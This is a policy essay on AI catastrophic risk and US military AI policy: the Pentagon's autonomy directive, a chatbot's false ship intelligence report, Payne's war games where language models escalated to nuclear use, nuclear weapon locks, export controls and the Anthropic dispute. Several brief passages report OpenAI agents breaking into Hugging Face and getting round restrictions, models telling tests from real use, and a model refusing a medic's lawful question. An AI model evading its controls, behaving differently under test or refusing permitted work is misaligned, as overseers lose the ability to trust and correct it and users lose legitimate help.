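The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had reached a similar position in February. The experts judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of human control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. They disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety. In August, Anthropic judged the risk of its AI starting a catastrophe to be low, but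 it was "less confident" of this than before.

Military contractors tend to think that enough work will produce trust in AI. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, describes a panel on defence against drones where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, took this view. The panellists expected humans to move gradually out of the operating loop, and wanted the armed forces to prepare for fast, reckless enemy agents, though the reckless agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. An air force can fire a counter-drone weapon thousands of times before relying on it, but developers may get only one attempt with a system that could overpower them.

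### How small a chance should count

A government can have good reason to guard against something that will probably never happen. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they weigh possible harms by their probability, and the Department of Transportation values each death avoided at about $13 million. At that rate, the death of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A measure that costs $10 billion is then worth having if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least one in 440,000.

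This calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations, so a strict nationalist could accept it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on such dangers, without relying on longtermism. The calculation also makes the dispute over exact probabilities less important, because an official doesn't need to choose between Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% if a cheap precaution is worth taking at either.

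But the same arithmetic would justify a measure costing $1 trillion if it lowered the chance by one in 4,400, and nobody could check whether it had. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in return. If there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves a thousand lives in expectation, yet almost nobody thinks you should pay. Goertzel blames this way of thinking for some of Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes, but concedes that it would be unfair to judge all effective altruists by him.

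Fear of AI is not a Pascal's mugging if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near the figures in the table. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 0.38% chance of happening in a given year. The sceptics have a stronger argument when they ask whether a particular policy would help. A delay might lower the risk by one in 440,000, or raise it by giving a less careful developer time to catch up, and multiplying either guess by a loss of $4.4 quadrillion makes it look decisive. The size of the loss is therefore a reason to look seriously for precautions and to take those whose benefit doesn't depend on such a guess, but it isn't enough by itself to justify any particular one.

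### What officials have done

The Breakthrough Journal's writers dismiss the fear that AI will cause human extinction, but they share much of the other concern about catastrophic risk, including the fear of mass death. They discuss a 2025 study in which RAND's researchers looked for ways that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers ruled out nuclear war as one of them, because the existing warheads could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people but not everyone. The writers think it absurd to find comfort in this, and want policy to concentrate on catastrophes that people could cause with AI.

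Michael's conduct suggests that he holds a similar view, since he will evidently accept some delay when the danger is hacking. In June, three months before he mocked the "doom loop", he worried about the weaponisation of AI models, by which he meant the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing. Stassis gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Trump had just ordered a voluntary clearinghouse through which the Pentagon can scan AI companies' systems for weaknesses before release. Michael said that companies with a model that could serve as a weapon could let the government examine it for 30 days, to find the power grids and public hospitals it might endanger. He gave OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" credit for agreeing. Thirty days is longer than the two weeks for which Anthropic, in its own attempt at pacing, keeps a new model away from research on more capable AI.

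Other parts of the government took precautions in the autumn. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA came in November. Such screening makes it harder to obtain the ingredients of a biological weapon. He reports in *AI #197* that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, joined two civilian agencies in a statement on advances in code-breaking and hacking. The government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break.

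All of these measures would make sense even if AI only ever did what its users asked, because people could still ask it to hack a hospital or design a virus. Someone who supports them therefore concedes that AI can help cause a catastrophe, but not that it might cause one by itself.

On September 25, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced two agreements with China that are harder to classify: a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The channel would help if a criminal used AI to attack Chinese banks. It would help even more if a swarm of agents like OpenAI's attacked them, because Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The channel covers a temporary loss of control, like the one in July, but does not commit either country to preventing one.

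On the 29th, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Internal controls could address fears of spies stealing a model or of a model escaping. The title is more revealing because it refers to systems far more capable than people, which would hardly need an agreement if they were certain to stay harmless. Trump signed the accord even though he had called AI fears a "hoax" that same month.

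The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it "morally binding". The clearinghouse is voluntary too. If the Pentagon spent 30 days examining a model and found that it would not stay under its developers' control, neither arrangement would let the government stop the model's release.

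## The case that attention to catastrophic risk strengthens defence

Safety advocates also argue that taking AI catastrophe seriously would make the armed forces stronger. They claim that unpredictable weapons are weak, that accident prevention made nuclear forces more useful, that many safety measures hold rivals back, and that punishing a cautious company deprives the country of talent, suppliers and allies. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

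### Weapons that do not do what their users intend

Commanders can want weapons that tell friends from enemies even if they don't worry about human extinction. New Lines Magazine recounts several friendly-fire cases, including one in March 2003 in which an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's software had mistaken the jet for an enemy missile. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down an American fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software.

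The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that other countries have not agreed on a definition.

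The directive permits autonomous weapons but sets conditions. Designers must show through realistic tests against an adaptive enemy that a weapon works as commanders expect. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander has set, and if it can't, it must stop or request instructions. The Department of Defense also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If engineers change the software, they must test it again.

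Three senior officials, including Michael as under secretary for research and engineering, must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins. A similar group reviews each weapon again before the armed forces receive it. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot tell how well the process works.

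On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise these rules and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect American troops and their allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a new public version. Just Security argued in July that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people use "autonomous weapons" for systems that work very differently.

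In April the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, which now envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new guidance says "completely autonomous systems" may be needed. The guidance also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

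Defence officials would object that testing takes time, and that soldiers also die when they lack a weapon. In Ukraine both sides change their drones and jammers within weeks, so a weapon can be obsolete after a year of tests. A Pentagon memorandum on drone defences, republished in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, applies this reasoning. Officials who approve such defences must treat delay as an operational risk and accept earlier test results for comparable decisions. They need not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed, and legal reviews should generally take ten days.

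These are sensible ways to save time when the equipment stays the same, but they work less well for AI models, whose behaviour can change with each release. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days, so the Pentagon will have to repeat its tests more often or rely on results from models it no longer uses.

Officials accept that weapons must be shown to work. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that Hegseth announced the command, which will cover drones and robots, at the end of September. Owen West, who leads the project to create it, wrote with a colleague that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They want to use competitions, exercises and combat to choose which systems to keep. Combat is a demanding test, but a weapon that fails it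 may kill the soldiers who are testing it. The command is due by October 2027. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the preparatory work.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report, written with the help of AI, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

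Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account of the mistake. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard report, and the officers who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report.

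CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon answered its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* inflated this to "almost started World War III". China might have done no more than protest a mistaken boarding, but the military still came close to using force against a nuclear-armed country because of an error nobody had checked.

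Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented this, because it covers weapons and the chatbot was an office tool. Officials told CNN that there is no common standard for verifying what such tools produce. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites CNN's sources as saying that AI has produced made-up information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The sources also said that analysts feel pressure to work faster and that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools.

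Higher output makes such errors harder to stop even if AI is no less accurate than a person. Suppose an office sends out 100 reports a month and two contain a serious error. If AI lets it write 1,000 with the same error rate, 20 will contain one. Reviewers must catch 18 of those to keep the number sent out at two, and the same number of reviewers will have a tenth of the time for each report.

A human check worked in the end, which supports the Pentagon's assurance that people remain in charge. But people often defer to machines they are supposed to supervise, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Parrish and colleagues blame this bias for the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They say the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter, and the crew believed the label despite contrary data.

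Mistakes in a war that uses AI can have causes other than faulty AI. When American forces struck the school in Minab, a record that could have warned them was in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images, but nobody updated the database. Better record-keeping might have saved the school, and the need for it was clear without any theory about superintelligence.

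The main weakness of the first claim is that it justifies careful engineering, which the Pentagon already requires in places. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September, the Pentagon's software developers have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI change that affects safety or security. Concern about catastrophic risk adds the more specific suspicion that a system that behaves well in ordinary tests may behave differently when the stakes rise.

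### Language models in nuclear war games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, found an example of such a change. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), he had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

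On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, described without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and informed only the side whose action had changed. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

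| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, all in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents raised its choice to the highest level. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. When one side made a nuclear threat or went further, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

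GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An evaluator who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained. The armed forces often face deadlines, so Payne's advice to test models with and without time pressure is useful to them whatever they think of effective altruism.

But Payne's results also support the officials who dislike cautious models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and lost every time to another model, despite having the stronger nuclear arsenal, because its opponents learned that it would not respond. Payne suspects that its caution comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and reward harmless ones, but he can't prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. If he is right, training that makes a chatbot pleasant could also make it a poor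 military adviser against an aggressive enemy.

Payne ran only twenty-one games, and those with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. His instructions gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one, and told some of them that their opportunity might not return, so the models may have been playing the parts the scenario suggested. He did not run the same games with people, and developers have since released newer models. He also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. They could still influence one, as the chatbot nearly did with the Chinese ship, by giving false information to people in a hurry.

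Payne cites two earlier studies, both from 2024, with broadly similar results. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

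Nuclear weapons must work whenever the president orders their use and must never explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because a device that prevents an unwanted explosion can also stop the weapon from working in a war. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through almost every step towards detonation. Parker Jones, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

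The month before, members of Congress had toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied fighters on alert with American nuclear bombs attached. There was little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist who was with them, took the problem to Sandia, where engineers developed what became the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

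Many officers resisted the locks. They feared a lock would jam or the code would arrive too late, and they saw the locks as a sign that politicians did not trust them. The Air Force put off installing locks on its long-range weapons for years. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that when locks came to the Minuteman missiles, the Air Force set the code to eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

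The locks on nuclear weapons made them more useful as well as safer. The United States could keep bombs ready near the front with allied crews without giving those crews the power to start a nuclear war. Poor safety, by contrast, limited how the military could deploy its weapons. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. The United States then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, although long-range missiles had already made the flights less important.

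Safety advocates can fairly conclude that a military may resist a safeguard and later depend on it, but the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI goes no further. A permissive action link, the lock on a nuclear weapon, is a separate part that engineers can test thousands of times without touching the warhead. Nobody can yet install a separate part that makes a language model follow its orders, because training affects the whole model and may change abilities the developers wanted to keep. A bomb also spends nearly all its life in storage, so its lock doesn't slow anyone down on an ordinary day, whereas a check on an AI tool takes time whenever someone uses the tool.

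The lock also only has to stop people, whereas an AI weapon might itself look for a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did this summer.

The comparison supports Michael on one point. The president controls the codes, and the engineers at Sandia have no say in when to use the weapon. Permissive action links are therefore a precedent for strong safeguards under government control, but not for requiring a supplier to approve exceptions by telephone.

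### Measures that hold rivals back

Besides slowing American laboratories, many safety advocates want export controls on advanced chips and better protection for model weights. Developers need tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and chips are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border. Even a hawk who isn't worried about extinction could support the controls, because if they work, China falls further behind and the United States can spend more time on testing without losing its lead.

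The Trump administration has been less strict. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had presumed it would reject such sales, began reviewing each application and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. Amodei compared the sales to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons.

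The Pentagon's main target of criticism was more hawkish than the president on selling chips to China. The Pentagon does not set chip policy, so the inconsistency is the administration's rather than Hegseth's or Michael's. But officials who say that a delay of a few months could lose the AI race still have to explain why selling China faster chips is not just as dangerous.

The administration says that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, and that a total ban would send their money to Huawei, which makes competing chips. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on research. Some evidence supports this. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. She counts it among five major Chinese models that appeared within about a month in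 early 2026. So export controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from building advanced models.

Export controls may still have slowed Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. GLM-5 shows that a company can build one model without Nvidia chips, but not that Huawei can make enough chips for a whole industry. Chip sales to China probably increase what its laboratories can do now, while the loss of dependence on American chips would take years to matter. If AI will be decisive within a few years, as officials who talk of a race often imply, the immediate gain to Chinese laboratories matters more.

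Protecting model weights from theft is less controversial. A thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Securing the weights does not stop a rival from training its own model on an American model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this.

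Other government safeguards are harder to apply to Chinese models than to American ones. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the government's new process for reviewing advanced AI exempts open models, which users can download and customise, including many Chinese ones. An unnamed executive at a company that officials had briefed on the policy told reporters that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The US government cannot make a Chinese company wait for a review, but it can test the company's model after release and warn American users. Reviewing only closed models creates extra work for the companies that are easier to supervise and leaves their foreign competitors unreviewed. That would be a poor result for both safety advocates and nationalists.

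### What the blacklisting has cost

Duffy, who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic endangers America's credibility. She writes that companies and allies trust American technology because they believe the private sector is free from government influence. Most of her argument was a prediction, since she wrote soon after Hegseth announced the designation. A divided appeals court has since upheld the designation in its narrower form.

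Several military contractors moved to other AI suppliers before any court had ruled, even though the armed forces were still using Claude in Iran. Anthropic lost business, but this is weak evidence of harm to defence, because the contractors found replacements. The harm would come later, if the replacements were worse or if too few competitors remained to keep prices down.

More than a week before the February deadline, an unnamed defence official told Axios that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be painful and that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". Suppliers who read this learn that refusing the Pentagon's terms can bring penalties beyond losing the contract. The day after announcing its own agreement, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. Duffy points out that termination is OpenAI's only means of enforcement. The right to terminate is less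 useful if the Pentagon may treat a company that leaves as a threat to national security.

There are no signs yet that suppliers are leaving the Pentagon in large numbers. OpenAI and xAI took on the classified work, and Duffy herself complains that Boeing, Lockheed, Palantir, Amazon and Google said almost nothing in public. She calls their silence acquiescence, but they could equally have been afraid, agreed with the Pentagon, or seen a chance to win Anthropic's customers.

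The evidence on talent is just as weak. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its deal with the Pentagon, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but one resignation and a brief do not show that engineers are leaving in large numbers. Duffy also names no allied government that changed its plans because of the designation. European governments that distrust American suppliers have older reasons too, including tariffs and Trump's remarks about NATO, so the effect of one contract dispute would be hard to isolate.

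Some of the damage would leave no record, such as start-ups deciding not to bid for military work and graduates never applying. Better evidence would include the number of bidders for AI contracts before and after February, the prices they ask and the exit clauses they demand. Until someone collects this evidence, the claim that the blacklisting weakened American defence is plausible but unproven.

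Duffy also overstates one comparison. She says the designation made American AI riskier for contractors to use, relative to Chinese open models, because no Chinese AI company had received the same designation. But the Pentagon has blocked its own staff from using Chinese AI, and a contractor that put a Chinese model into a weapon would have far more trouble than one that used Claude.

### When a refusal is the failure

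The first claim, that weapons should do what their users intend, can also be used against safety advocates, because a model that refuses a lawful order is not doing what its user intends. If a medic asks how a nerve agent affects the body and the model refuses because it classes the question as one about chemical weapons, the safeguard has failed, as a missile does when it turns round.

A model's developer and its user may want different things, so calling the model "aligned" does not specify whose wishes it should follow. An army has good reason to insist that the models it uses follow its own wishes, within the law. Safety advocates can accept this when a medic asks a question, but they would object if it meant removing every safeguard, because a model with none would also help a spy who had stolen an officer's password.

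A practical answer is to measure both kinds of error. Testers can give a military version of a model a thousand legitimate requests and a thousand forbidden ones, then count how many legitimate requests it refuses and how many forbidden ones it obeys. Developers could then reduce refusals for verified military users without lifting the same limits for everyone.

### Other aims under the name of safety

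Officials also suspect that people use "safety" to hide commercial or political aims. Chip controls protect American laboratories from Chinese competitors, and a rule against open models would help companies that sell closed ones. The executive who complained about open models may well work for such a company, but the complaint could still be right.

The political suspicion also has some basis. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, because Google had tuned it to show diverse people without accounting for historical context. Google apologised and stopped it from making pictures of people. Hegseth banned models with "ideological tuning" that interferes with truthful answers in his January memorandum. An officer who remembers the Gemini pictures could reasonably wonder what else a developer has trained into a model in the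 name of responsibility.

But Gemini's fault was easy to describe and test for, and it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. For any safeguard, the Pentagon can ask which accident it prevents and what evidence shows that it works. Safeguards against helping to make nerve gas would easily pass that test, unlike a preference about the politics of historical pictures. Officials can also use security as a cover for other motives, as the one who wanted Anthropic to "pay a price" made fairly plain.

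### Whether the warnings invited the state in

Casey Mock, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in March 2026 that the movement had brought the dispute with Hegseth on itself. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (BB, 2026) reprints much of his essay. Mock says effective altruists and their allies spent years telling Washington that AI was the most important technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. He compares Hegseth to a child who demands a toy after seeing too many advertisements for it. He also argues that when policymakers accepted these claims about AI, they gave up the case for governing it like any other technology.

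The history of the atomic bomb shows that a warning of catastrophe can strengthen defence. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme. In 1945 Szilard unsuccessfully petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

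In his 2023 order on AI, Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, and many safety advocates approved. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms. Congress passed the Act in 1950, but safety advocates helped make its use on AI companies seem normal.

Mock's account explains less of the Pentagon's behaviour than he suggests. Project Maven and China's national AI plan both date from 2017, well before chatbots made extinction a popular subject. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities directly to Amodei, and the military was using it in real operations, so it is unsurprising that he wanted full control of it. Trump and Michael also dismiss the warnings, so the warnings can't have persuaded them that AI is dangerous. In the most plausible version of Mock's argument, officials accepted the warnings'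 premise that AI is powerful but rejected the conclusion that it is dangerous.

Mock is wrong that the movement never considered what impulsive or hostile leaders might do with AI. Longtermists have long feared that a dictator could use it to make his rule permanent, and Amodei's January essay was partly about that. Mock also claimed that nearly all their predictions had failed, but four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

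If Mock is right about the effect, safety advocates have a reason to choose their words more carefully. They could describe particular failures, such as the false report about the ship, without promising that whoever owns the technology will rule the world. But their fear of losing control depends on how powerful AI could become, so they cannot warn officials about that danger without also telling them how much there is to gain.
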